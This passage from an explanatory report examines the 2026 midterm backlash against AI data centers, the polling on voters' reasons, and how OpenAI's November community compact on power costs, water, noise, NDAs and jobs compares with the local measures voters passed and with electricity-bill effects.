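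The ranking is least certain at the bottom, because the evidence on tax breaks and jobs comes mostly from interviews and focus groups. The order also changes with local conditions, since water will matter more in a dry county and land will matter more where the site is a working farm.

People's stated reasons may also be incomplete. Lundry argues that the landslides were really about the cost of living, because people who can't vote on grocery prices can still vote against a large campus beside their subdivision, especially if they expect it to raise their power bill. Persily thought broader anxiety about AI was affecting how people saw the data centers, though he cautioned against dismissing their objections as irrational. Mamo heard less about any one harm than about the world changing too fast and beyond people's control.

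These explanations overlap but have different consequences for a developer. A company can pay more of the cost of the grid, but it can't do much about inflation or a general unease with AI. Explaining what data centers are for may not help. When Buchanan's focus groups heard that data centers run services like GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centers were needed.

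### Did the issue decide races for office?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins on the same day, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centers. The next morning, before most of the polling was available, Hashim, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) softened that conclusion slightly two days later, saying that people had not voted on AI alone but that it was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption.

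The polls seem to contradict one another on how much AI and data centers mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and about one in four in the AP's poll called AI data centers crucial. But only 3% in TrueDot's survey named data centers as their most important issue, ranking them 14th out of 15, and AI came last with 1% in polling by Buchanan's firm, Cygnal.

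Most of the gap comes from differences in the questions. NBC let people call any number of issues important, while a question about the single most important issue leaves out those that people rank second or third. In NBC's poll, 90% called government corruption important, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Data centers came well behind all four.

TrueDot tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only people who said yes were asked how much. Counting everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. More people say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes it did than when they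 have an easy way to say it didn't. The random split makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low number. The same effect probably raised NBC's figure.

Even 33% is a lot of people for an issue that hardly existed in national politics two years earlier, but an issue can influence voters without changing their votes. A Democrat who dislikes data centers and votes for a Democrat can honestly say that the issue mattered, even if they would have voted the same way without it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, which helped the party. Most Republicans also opposed data centers, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

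The case against Hashim's view relies partly on individual races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown spent millions on ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), published in August. Brown won by about five points. Annie Andrews beat a Republican senator in South Carolina after running ads against "Data Center Darline." Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) pointed to a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

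These examples are weak evidence that attacking data centers won votes, because Democrats won almost everywhere in 2026, including places where few people had expected it. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue mattered a great deal, but concedes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, so that the ads no longer set a Democrat apart. Another possibility is that candidates in the hardest races were the most likely to try the message. Either explanation could account for the pattern without showing that the ads won votes.

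Texas and Pennsylvania fit Reason's explanation, because both governors moved against data centers before the election but their results split by party. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, paused new grid connections for data centers in August and lost. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached and won. Mamo took both shifts as signs of growing public resistance, and they may be.

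Newsweek's evidence has a similar problem. It scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI "boosters." But Republicans in Congress leaned toward the booster end on data centers, averaging 3.64 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Democrats averaged 1.97. Many Republicans who kept their seats were probably boosters too, and Newsweek didn't compare the two groups. For the Senate, it also gives two out of five as 60%, which is correct only if one adds a third senator, who had taken large donations from the industry.

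Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, has the most direct evidence that the issue helped Democrats. In Hart Research's post-election poll for the group, voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points. Neither party had an edge in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group also cited $311 million of spending on ads that mentioned AI data centers, about three-quarters of it by Democrats. An advantage on one issue can help a party at the margin, but Climate Power has a stake in this finding because it wants Democrats to campaign on clean energy for data centers. Voters who are already angry with one party also tend to prefer the other on most issues. The spending shows what campaigns believed, and that belief changed. Just before the election, operatives from both parties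 told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

The UMass researchers claim more modestly that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses. Their survey shows how this could have happened, since half of Republicans opposed a local data center and might have been open to a Democrat who agreed with them. But they ran the survey in August, so it can't show what those people did in November. That would require interviewing the same voters before and after the election to see who switched.

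So Hashim's view holds up reasonably well for Congress, though the issue could have tipped a few close races. The evidence that it affected results is stronger for local office, where voters often knew which officials had approved a project. Piqua's voters removed three commissioners on the day they banned data centers. Voters in Festus and Independence had ousted council members earlier in the year, when there was no national wave to explain the losses.

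## Was OpenAI's compact a response to the vote?

OpenAI announced the compact in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* on Thursday, November 5, two days after the vote. Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) presented it as a reaction to the vote. OpenAI says it was working on the pledges before the vote, according to *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (Moon, 2026). But on the day of the release, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that voters had made their concerns clear and "we need to listen and respond with concrete action," as quoted in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026).

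Both accounts can be true. OpenAI had made many of the promises in public by the end of August, so the November results can't have prompted those promises. The vote may still have affected how OpenAI presented them, and the company had planned the release around the election.

### What OpenAI had already promised

The main earlier document is OpenAI's January 2026 plan, *Stargate Community*. In it, the company committed to "paying our own way on energy" so that its sites would not raise local electricity prices. It also said every Stargate site would get its own plan, based on what residents wanted.

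Depending on the site, OpenAI might fund new power plants and batteries outright or pay for additions to the existing grid. It would also work with utilities on curtailment, reducing a site's power use when supply was short. It promised to favor cooling systems that need little water and to set up training academies near its sites, starting in Abilene that spring.

Much of the plan described deals that OpenAI's partners were already making. In Port Washington, Oracle and Vantage were to cover all the investment in power infrastructure through a special electricity rate, which OpenAI described as "proposed" and which still needed approval. Partners in Wisconsin would also spend at least $175 million on local infrastructure and water restoration. In Saline Township, the project would finance a new battery installation for the utility DTE Energy. These terms did not satisfy Port Washington's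 voters, who three months later gave themselves a veto over large tax districts.

OpenAI's January plan followed a similar pledge on electricity prices that Microsoft had recently made, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises AI data centers won't raise local electricity prices*. In the plan, OpenAI welcomed Microsoft's commitments and pointed out that they apply to the sites Microsoft builds for it. The White House and a bipartisan group of governors also wanted grid operators to add capacity and slow price increases, partly by getting technology companies to pay for power plants, Ramesh wrote in The American Bazaar. The industry was therefore already under pressure to make this kind of promise in January.

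**Effingham County, Georgia.** OpenAI became more specific in the summer. On July 22 it announced Project Camellia, a data center near Savannah for which Georgia Power will supply 3.2 GW, in phases between 2028 and 2032. The terms are in OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026):

- $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project, separate from taxes;
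- the full cost of the electricity service and of the infrastructure the site needs;
- cuts in the site's power use at times of high demand, before households are affected;
- a yearly public audit by an independent firm.

OpenAI said it would write these commitments into a "Georgia Community Compact", so it was using the word "compact" more than three months before the election.

OpenAI is paying $4.8 million of the $80 million for free breakfast and lunch in the county's schools this school year, according to Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals*. Sataua puts the number of students at 14,000. At that rate, the whole $80 million would buy about 17 years of school meals. The $80 million is less than 0.3% of the cost of the data center, which The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre* put at $30 billion.

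The promise on electricity costs partly restated existing rules. OpenAI noted that Georgia's utility commission already bars Georgia Power from passing the project's costs on to existing customers.

**Pike County, Ohio.** OpenAI (2026) announced on August 17 that it would join a larger project at a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, with room for computing equipment that draws about 8 GW. OpenAI pledged $40 million for a community grant fund, in addition to the $40 million SB Energy had already promised. It also promised a yearly public report on hiring, community investment, water and energy, and said it would help shape an "Ohio Community Compact." According to OpenAI, families in the county have since named childcare as a priority.

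OpenAI valued its Ohio offer, together with SB Energy's, at more than $160 million. About half of that, $84 million, is credits for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, at $100 for each eligible student in the state. Georgia students can get up to $71 million in credits on the same terms. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and many students may never use them, so the grant funds are a better measure of what it is giving.

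Much larger sums in Pike County depend on a tax deal. On November 18, two weeks after the vote, Pike County (2026) asked for public comment on draft terms under which SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion to the county, its schools and other local bodies in exchange for a 15-year property tax exemption on each building. The total assumes 17 buildings, and SB Energy would owe only $120 million of it if no building was running. Whether this is a good deal for the county depends mainly on how many buildings go up and how much tax they would otherwise owe.

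OpenAI was responding to politicians before the November votes. In a letter of August 7, OpenAI (2026) promised to meet Governor Abbott's standards for data centers in Texas, which it said largely reflected what it already did. The letter covered OpenAI paying its own costs, water conservation, noise, light, traffic, and the disclosure of information about electricity use and public incentives.

The Next Web similarly described the Georgia offer as a "charm offensive" at a time of fierce local opposition. Six places had already voted for limits on data centers by the end of August, so OpenAI had evidence of the opposition before the November results.

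### The week of the election

*Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), reported on November 1, two days before the vote, that OpenAI would start a policy and publicity campaign right after the election. The plans included community compacts, proposals for state laws and a new name for data centers, "AI compute campuses." Lehane's team had been collecting proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged."

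The column appeared before anyone knew the results, so it is the best evidence that OpenAI had prepared the compact in advance. It makes the release look less spontaneous than it does in Lehane's LinkedIn post. OpenAI would have responded with a compact whether voters had passed 40 limits or 20.

The column also suggests who the intended audience was. Democrats were expected to win at least the House, and OpenAI wanted to align itself with the new Congress. It planned to begin during the session that opened on November 9, before the new members took their seats, and it also had the 2028 presidential candidates in mind. Publishing after the election makes more sense if the audience was lawmakers and future candidates, since October would have been a better time to win over voters in Ohio's towns. Meta was also preparing for a change of power by trying to strengthen its ties with Democrats.

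OpenAI released one part of the package before the vote. On November 2 it launched a program to develop ways for its future sites to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. The announcement, *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, already called the sites "compute campuses."

On the same day, Politico published a memo in which Lehane sounded much less conciliatory. He imagined Democratic candidates raising their hands at an early 2028 event to support a data center moratorium, and wrote that six months later the United States could lose its lead in AI to China for lack of computing power. He compared such a pledge to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq, which later hurt several Democrats who had supported it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, also reported Lehane's claim that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese influence operations in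 the United States that spread the message that AI construction was raising household electricity bills.

Three days later Lehane acknowledged on LinkedIn that data centers had come to stand for people's worries about affordability, corporate power and the loss of local control. The results may not have changed his mind or even his tone, since he had already told VandeHei and Allen that the debate was "democracy in action" and that communities should hold companies accountable. In the memo he also attacked a national moratorium, which the compact does not accept either. He wrote the memo for presidential candidates and the post for a public that had just voted, so the audience probably explains much of the difference between them.

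OpenAI didn't scale back its growth plans after the vote. By the weekend, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would press ahead with building data centers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Reuters said the company was moving quickly to counter fears about the new Congress, which again suggests that Washington mattered to OpenAI at least as much as the local measures did.

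### What changed between January and November

The table sets the compact beside OpenAI's earlier promises. The middle column combines the Georgia, Texas and Ohio commitments, none of which applied everywhere.

| Subject | January plan | July and August | November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Every Stargate site | Single projects, or one state | Future sites that OpenAI owns and operates |
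| Electricity costs | Pay its own way, so that prices don't rise | Pay the full cost of serving the site (Georgia) | Pay the full cost of power and infrastructure, with financial assurance before major spending |
| Curtailment | One possible measure | Cuts before households are affected (Georgia) | Separate program, launched November 2 |
| Water | Prefer closed loops or low-water cooling | Closed loops (Georgia and Ohio) | Same preference, plus a water plan and published use for each site |
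| Noise | No promise | Manage it responsibly (Texas) | Independent studies before opening and every year afterward |
| NDAs | No promise | No promise | None with public officials, apart from some exceptions |
| Jobs | Training academies | Priority for local workers (Ohio) | Published job estimates and yearly reports on hiring |
| Community money | Sums for particular sites | $80 million (Georgia), $40 million (Ohio) | Lasting investment in priorities that residents help choose |
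| Public reporting | No general promise | Yearly audit (Georgia), yearly report (Ohio) | Yearly report for each site |

Most of the November promises build on earlier OpenAI statements. The company told Gioino that the compact had been months in the making, which fits the table. It also said this was the first time it had put a number of its existing pledges in writing. That can be true of only some of them, since it had already published the January plan and the Georgia and Ohio terms on its website. Under the compact, promises once made to a single county now apply to a whole class of future sites.

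The financial assurance, the independent noise studies and the promise on NDAs have no close equivalent in the earlier documents. If the vote changed the compact's content, these are probably the parts it changed.

OpenAI's assurance differs from the bond that voters in Perry, Ohio, had demanded two days before, although Gioino describes them as the same safeguard. Perry's bond protects the village's tax revenue, while OpenAI's assurance protects a utility's other customers if the utility builds equipment for a project that then shrinks or fails. Perry's measure was also public before election day, so OpenAI could have borrowed the idea without waiting for the result.

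Secrecy was also an old grievance, and Microsoft too has promised to give up NDAs with local governments. The Texas letter had mentioned noise in August. OpenAI probably had too little time between Tuesday night and Thursday morning to draft new obligations for all its future sites and have its lawyers and engineers check them, though it could have toughened a clause or two. Only a draft from before November 3 would show whether it did.

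The compact is in one respect narrower than the January plan, which covered every Stargate site, including those that partners build. The new promises apply only to sites that OpenAI both owns and operates. That seems to leave out Pike County, although residents there may still get their own compact.

The narrower scope fits a change in OpenAI's business and is hard to explain as a concession to voters. In January OpenAI relied mostly on partners to develop its sites, and it could point to their deals with utilities. By July it was designing and developing the Georgia project itself. A developer has to negotiate directly with the county, the utility and the neighbors, so OpenAI would have needed standard terms however the votes had gone.

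## What does the compact promise, and which objections does it address?

The compact is a template for local compacts. Each future site that OpenAI owns and operates will get one, which adds local priorities to a list of commitments that apply everywhere. The list, which Slashdot reproduced from OpenAI's announcement, has three parts: paying for energy and infrastructure, protecting local resources, and creating opportunities for local workers and businesses.

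The list contains no numbers, so it doesn't specify a dollar amount, a noise level, a volume of water or a share of jobs. Most of its deadlines are events, such as the start of operations, rather than dates. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because a water limit that made sense in west Texas might be pointless in coastal Georgia. In August OpenAI said the compact it was preparing with residents in Ohio would turn its promises there into specific, public measures. But until a town has a local compact like that, it can't tell from the national list how much it would get.

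### Consultation, a local contact and yearly reports

OpenAI promises to engage residents "early enough to ensure their input shapes project plans." This addresses the complaint from Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, where the public learned of a project 14 months after the city's development corporation had agreed to keep it secret. It also addresses the broader feeling that nobody in charge is listening.

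Developers' plans stay open to change for years, but the earlier residents get involved, the more they can hope to change. Before a developer chooses a site, residents might persuade it to build elsewhere. Once it has the land and a power connection, they can probably influence only details such as where the buildings stand or how high a sound wall is.

OpenAI's project in Effingham County, Georgia, gives some idea of what the company means by its compact. The Current GA (2026) reported that a county planner filed a form for the state's review on July 22, hours after the project became public, and left blank the spaces for water use, energy supply and environmental effects. The county manager, Tim Callanan, said the county could fill them in only after the state sent its feedback, which would then go into OpenAI's formal site plan. A regional commission had up to 30 days to evaluate the project.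 The county could begin its own reviews of engineering, stormwater, fire safety and noise only after that evaluation.

So residents of Effingham heard about the project while much of the design was still undecided, which is better than what happened in Beaver Dam. But OpenAI had already chosen the location, and people had to form a view of the project before anyone had described its effects to them. The compact would allow the same sequence again. A promise to hold a public meeting before buying land or asking for a rezoning would have been easy to write and check.

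The local contact is a smaller but practical promise, since people who live beside a noisy building need someone to call. OpenAI says the contact will be available throughout the life of the campus. But Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reported that the contact and the yearly updates would start once construction was under way. If so, residents would have no named contact during the months when their input is supposed to shape the plans.

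OpenAI will also report publicly each year on how it is doing at each site. Residents can use the reports to compare promises with results, but OpenAI will be assessing its own performance. In Georgia it had promised a yearly audit by an independent firm, but the national compact calls for independence only in the noise studies. Residents could check some of the other figures themselves, at least where a site buys its water from a public utility that meters it.

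### Electricity and infrastructure

Higher electricity bills were the most common objection in the polls, and the compact addresses them first. OpenAI promises to pay the full cost of the electricity it uses and of the infrastructure needed to serve its sites, and to provide financial assurances before "major spending" begins.

The assurances address the risk that a customer cancels its project or builds only half of it. A utility may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lines and substations for that one customer, expecting it to pay them off over many years. If the customer backs out, the utility still has the debt and will normally ask its regulator to let it recover the money from its other customers. Cash or a guarantee pledged in advance gives the utility another way to recover it.

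This clause is one of the more precise because OpenAI names the risk, the people it wants to protect and a point by which the protection must be in place. It doesn't specify the assurance's size, form or duration, or define "major" spending. If a utility starts ordering transformers before anyone considers the spending major, other customers could be exposed to the risk for a while.

The clause is about who pays, and it doesn't oblige OpenAI to add any power supply. Some earlier deals did more. For a Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI said in January that its partner SB Energy planned to build new generation and storage to supply most of the power. (Whether paying the full cost is enough to protect the neighbors' bills is the subject of the next section.)

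A related objection is strain on the grid. Deutscher lists cutting power use when demand is high among OpenAI's new commitments, but it isn't among those that apply to every site. The firm example is Effingham County, where Georgia Power may cut deliveries by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). That is a little under a third of the 3.2 GW the site will eventually draw. Another town would have to get a similar term into its own local compact or rely on its utility to negotiate one.

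Other companies have also offered to pay their own way. On the day OpenAI published the compact, Google promised to cover the electricity costs of a $17 billion data center in Wyoming and to finance the related grid upgrades, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in February, Deutscher noted. A town negotiating with any of these companies can probably treat this promise as the starting point.

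### Water, construction plans and noise

OpenAI promises to write a water plan for each site, "prioritize closed-loop or low-water cooling" and publish how much water and electricity each site uses. The word "prioritize" leaves room for evaporative cooling where OpenAI decides that the alternatives cost too much. Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity, especially in hot weather, so saving water can add to the electricity demand that people worry will raise their bills.

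OpenAI doesn't say what a water plan must contain. A useful one would name the source of the water, set a yearly maximum and explain what the site will do in a drought. The limit can be a simple number, like Grove City's threshold of 500,000 gallons a day. Publishing a site's water use would still settle arguments that are now based on guesses. But the figures will come out only after the site has used the water, and a yearly total could hide a high peak in August, when supplies are lowest.

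OpenAI promises independent noise studies before a data center begins operating and every year afterward. The yearly studies are the best part of this clause, because a data center can get louder as its operator adds servers and cooling equipment.

Accounts differ on when the first noise study would be published. Deutscher wrote that noise projections would come out before construction, while OpenAI's own wording is before operations. If the study comes out before construction, the cooling fans can still be moved to the far side of the building. By the time a site is ready to open, the fans are installed and the remedy is more likely to be a wall. OpenAI uses the same phrase for its construction plans, which would be of little use after construction, so it may intend to publish both much earlier. A local compact could settle this by giving a date. Mullick (2026), in *OpenAI launches campaign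 to win public support for data centers*, also reported that residents would get information about the expected effects on traffic, noise and lighting.

The larger gap is that OpenAI promises to measure the noise but not to keep it below any level. The company hasn't committed to fixing a site that a study finds too loud, so residents would have to rely on the local noise ordinance, if there is one. OpenAI also doesn't say who will choose the independent firm.

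### Will OpenAI stop using NDAs, or only stop requiring them?

Nondisclosure agreements have become a grievance in their own right. In Boyce, Louisiana, they kept the talks over a data center from residents, who were surprised to learn of it, as Hawkins (2026), in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, reported. An investigation by the Gulf States Newsroom in March found that dozens of elected officials in the state had signed them for large projects. By the time people hear of a project, officials may have finished negotiating its tax breaks, according to Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*

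Reports differ on what OpenAI promised about NDAs. Deutscher and EconoTimes wrote that the company had pledged not to use them with public officials. Sataua wrote that OpenAI would not *require* officials to sign one as a condition of discussions or negotiations. The second promise is weaker because officials could still sign voluntarily, and those in a town competing with its neighbors for a multibillion-dollar project might well do so.

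OpenAI's announcement contains the stronger version, "we will not use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with public officials", followed by some exceptions. Sataua was describing the terms of the compact itself, so the weaker version probably comes from that document. If so, the reports differ because OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. It is fair to hold OpenAI to the stronger version because the company made that promise publicly. A town drafting a local compact should copy the sentence from the announcement.

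The exceptions may matter more than the verb. OpenAI will still allow "narrow protections" for four kinds of information:

- legitimate security information, which could reasonably include the layout of guards, cameras and network connections;
- trade secrets, such as the design of a cooling system or a server rack;
- proprietary information, a loose term for almost anything a company regards as its own;
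- competitively sensitive information, which is looser still.

The first two are hard to object to, because a town can decide whether it wants the building without seeing the wiring diagrams. The last two could cover most of what residents complained about, because competition is the industry's main reason for secrecy. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, told a conference in November that an NDA prevents towns that are competing for a project from learning which properties the developer is considering. She said developers also want to keep the possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans private at that stage, Saxena reported. OpenAI could describe each of these as competitively sensitive. Its use of the word "narrow" suggests that it doesn't intend to, but it hasn't said who decides what qualifies.

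A straightforward reading of OpenAI's promise would rule out an NDA like the one in Beaver Dam, which hid the project's existence. But the city's development corporation signed that NDA, and it is unclear whether such a body counts as "public officials." Meta also worked through shell companies, which OpenAI's list doesn't mention, so even officials who are free to talk may not know who the buyer is.

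Partners can also sign NDAs. Saxena noted that a Wisconsin project for OpenAI still involves two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state economic development agency.

Microsoft and Amazon had already given up NDAs with local governments, Microsoft in March and Amazon in October, a few days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. McDonald doubts that the agreements hide much once work starts on a site, since the workers "tell the whole town." But by then it is usually too late to petition for a vote.

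### Jobs and money for the community

OpenAI promises to publish the number of jobs it expects each site to create, work with unions and training providers to prepare residents for them, and report each year on hiring and apprenticeships. These commitments respond to the complaint that a data center takes up a lot of land and employs almost nobody.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that older data centers were "some version of a black box in a pasture" and did little for the local economy. He argued that AI sites are different because their hardware needs upgrading every three to five years, which creates work long after construction ends. Mullick reported that Lehane expected the southern Ohio site to bring 2,500 long-term jobs at an average salary of $80,000.

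That would be a payroll of $200 million a year, which is a lot for a rural county. But the site would have only about 300 jobs per gigawatt if it reaches its planned 8 GW. The argument about upgrades is plausible, though specialized crews that install servers may travel from site to site instead of living near one. OpenAI has made a forecast that residents can check later, and the compact would extend that practice to OpenAI's future sites. Comparing the forecast with the results will be more informative if OpenAI counts permanent jobs separately from construction work, and residents separately from people who moved in.

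The compact does not promise how many of the jobs will go to local people or what they will pay. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, offers a template for agreements between developers and community groups that does address both. It would reserve at least 40–50% of jobs for local residents and require the prevailing wage, which is the standard local pay for a trade. It also calls for new environmental studies every five years. The hiring quota could be hard to meet in a small county, which may not have enough electricians. OpenAI could have promised a target for each site instead of a single national figure.

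In the last clause, OpenAI promises "sustained investments in priorities residents help select." Families plainly want the school meals in Effingham County and the childcare in Pike County, Ohio, both of which came out of this kind of consultation. OpenAI is making the $6 million childcare commitment jointly with SB Energy.

As a promise to the next town, though, this clause is the vaguest in the compact. OpenAI doesn't name an amount, even as a share of its spending on the site, or say how long "sustained" is. Residents will "help select" the priorities, so the company apparently keeps the final choice. OpenAI also doesn't say whether residents will take part through a vote, a survey or a committee, and a committee of local business owners might choose quite differently from the people who signed petitions.

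Community funding also doesn't reach people in proportion to the harm they bear. A county-wide program helps every family with children at school, while the noise and traffic affect the few hundred households nearest the site. Those households depend on the noise and construction clauses being effective.

### Objections that the compact leaves out

Several of the objections in the polls have no matching commitment on OpenAI's list:

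1. **Loss of land.** OpenAI doesn't promise to avoid farmland, to prefer old industrial sites or to keep a minimum distance from homes and schools. Early consultation might lead to any of these in a particular place. But for people who oppose a project because they like the fields as they are, a better-designed campus on the same fields solves nothing.
2. **Tax breaks.** OpenAI doesn't say it will turn them down or accept conditions on them. Its policy blueprint does take up the subject, and asks governments to publish the terms of their incentives, attach measurable commitments and recover the money when developers fall short, EconoTimes reported.
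3. **Air pollution.** The list doesn't mention exhaust from backup generators or on-site power plants. Brittani Clayman, whose company supplies fuel for backup generators, named the fuel they burn as one of residents' common concerns, according to Saxena.
4. **AI itself.** No promise about a building can do much for people who worry most about harms from AI.

The gap on tax breaks is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI has already recommended good terms to lawmakers and could offer to accept them at its own sites now. The argument for waiting is that a company that accepts extra conditions alone will pay more than its rivals for the same kind of site. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI made a broader argument of this kind, saying that voluntary commitments need the support of public rules. OpenAI made its promises on electricity costs and NDAs without waiting for such rules, but in those cases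 it was following companies that had already made similar promises.

### The promises beside what voters passed

The table compares OpenAI's list with measures that voters approved on November 3. It leaves out the advisory votes, which didn't require anything, and the proposals that voters rejected.

| What voters passed | Closest promise from OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio: a financial guarantee before a developer gets certain tax breaks | Financial assurances before major spending | Perry protects the village's tax revenue; OpenAI protects other electricity customers |
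| Perry: noise limits for developers who want those tax breaks | Independent noise studies | OpenAI will measure noise but sets no limit |
| Grove City, Ohio: a citywide vote on projects above 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day | Early consultation | Residents can give their views but can't refuse |
| Janesville, Wisconsin: a citywide vote on projects above $450 million at a former factory site | Early consultation | Same as in Grove City |
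| Monroe and Sprigg townships, Ohio: zoning for unincorporated land | Published construction plans | OpenAI promises nothing about where it will build |
| Three places in Maine: a six-month halt | None | OpenAI doesn't promise to wait |
| Sunbury, Ohio, and others: a ban on large data centers | None | Sites built for AI are nearly always too big |
| Alhambra, California; Edgewater, Florida; and others: a ban on all data centers | None | No terms would satisfy the ban |

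Perry is the closest match, since in both cases the developer pledges money before others take a risk on its project. But a village that loses tax revenue could not collect on a guarantee written for a utility, so OpenAI would need to post a separate guarantee for each.

Voters in Grove City and Janesville kept the decision for themselves. OpenAI's compact doesn't give residents that power. It gives them a say in the plans, but the company decides how to respond. OpenAI could change this without a new law by promising to withdraw from a site if a local vote goes against it, though this would expose the company to the same uncertainty that business groups complained about in Janesville. The compact could still help OpenAI in places where a developer has to win an election, because a local compact with firm numbers would give the developer something to campaign on.

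Most of the measures went further than either of these. Of the 25 binding limits that voters approved, 17 are full or partial bans and three are six-month halts. Perry's is the only one that simply sets a price for building.

This makes it hard to accept Gioino's view that voters wanted limits on data centers rather than full bans. That view holds for small data centers, which most of the bans still allow, but Gioino concedes that a gigawatt campus could not be built. Sunbury's limit passed with 79% of the vote after Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus there.

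In most of these places, voters could choose only between a ban and no new rule, so those who chose the ban might have accepted good terms if these had been on the ballot. Perry's voters could vote for conditions, and they backed them more strongly than most towns backed a ban. But Perry is only one village, and a ban wasn't on its ballot.

Better promises cannot get a banned project built unless voters or officials change the law again. In Hubbard, Ohio, 76% voted for a ban, and the mayor has since said that a proposed 300 MW project there is dead.

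## Would OpenAI's payments keep its neighbors' electricity bills from rising?

OpenAI's payments would only partly protect its neighbors from higher bills. If OpenAI pays for its own electricity and the equipment that delivers it, as it promises in the compact, its neighbors avoid the most obvious costs of a data center. But a very large customer can also make electricity scarcer, which raises prices for everyone in the region. None of the commitments that apply to every site addresses that problem, which has already cost customers in the country's largest power market billions of dollars.

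### How the costs reach other people

A utility recovers its yearly costs, including interest and an allowed profit, from its customers. The state utility commission decides how much of the total households, shops and offices, and industry each pay. A cost that one customer caused can therefore end up on other people's bills without anyone deciding to subsidize that customer.

In the simplest case, the utility builds lines, substations or power plants for the data center and adds the expense to the costs shared by all customers. The commission divides those costs among groups of customers, often according to how much each group uses when demand peaks, so households pay for part of the new equipment.

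A stranded cost is a cost left to a utility's other customers when the utility builds for a project that then shrinks or never opens. OpenAI's financial assurance addresses this risk.

Scarcity raises bills through the market rather than through the utility's accounts. In much of the country, utilities buy electricity, or the right to call on a power plant, in auctions where the most expensive plant needed sets the price for all the others. A new data center forces buyers to turn to more expensive plants, which raises the price of everything sold in the auction, including the power that households were already buying. Other customers' bills can therefore rise even if the data center pays its own in full.

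A large customer can also lower other customers' bills. A utility has to pay for the wires and plants it already owns, however much electricity flows through them. If a data center helps pay those fixed costs and adds few new ones, other customers pay less. OpenAI made this argument about Saline Township, Michigan, in its January plan. The company said the utility would supply the site mostly from existing plants and the project's payments would help cover the grid's fixed costs.

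### An example with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that a utility serves a million households and spends $2 billion on lines and plants for a 1,000 MW data center. With interest and profit, the equipment costs $200 million a year. If the commission assigns 40% of that to households, they pay $80 million a year, or $80 each. They pay nothing for the equipment if the data center covers the full $200 million.

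Now suppose the data center does pay all its own costs, but its demand makes supply tighter across the region. Utilities pay power plants to be available, at a price per megawatt per day. If that price rises by $50 and the households together need 3,000 MW, the extra cost is $50 × 3,000 × 365, or $54.75 million a year. Each household pays about $55 more a year.

The table includes two more cases. In one, the data center closes and the money it pledged runs out. In the other, the data center pays $40 million a year toward old grid costs that households would otherwise pay.

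| What the data center pays | What else happens | Change per household, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the new equipment | Households pay the other 40% | +$80 |
| All of the new equipment | Nothing | $0 |
| All of it, until it closes | The pledge runs out and households take on 40% of the remaining cost | +$80 |
| All of it | Scarcity adds $50 per MW-day | About +$55 |
| All of it, plus $40 million toward the old grid | Scarcity adds $50 per MW-day | About +$15 |

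If the contribution to the old grid were $60 million, each household would pay about $5 less. So the same data center could raise or lower bills, depending on two amounts that have nothing to do with whether it paid for its own equipment.

The size of the pledge also matters. A $600 million pledge from the data center would cover three years of payments on the equipment, but a utility typically pays off a plant over decades. Households could be exposed to the remaining costs for most of that time unless another large customer took over the site.

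OpenAI's promise to pay the full cost of its electricity and infrastructure covers shared costs. Its financial assurance covers stranded costs, up to whatever amount it pledges. Neither covers scarcity, because the $55 in the example is a higher price for serving everyone else, not a cost of serving the data center.

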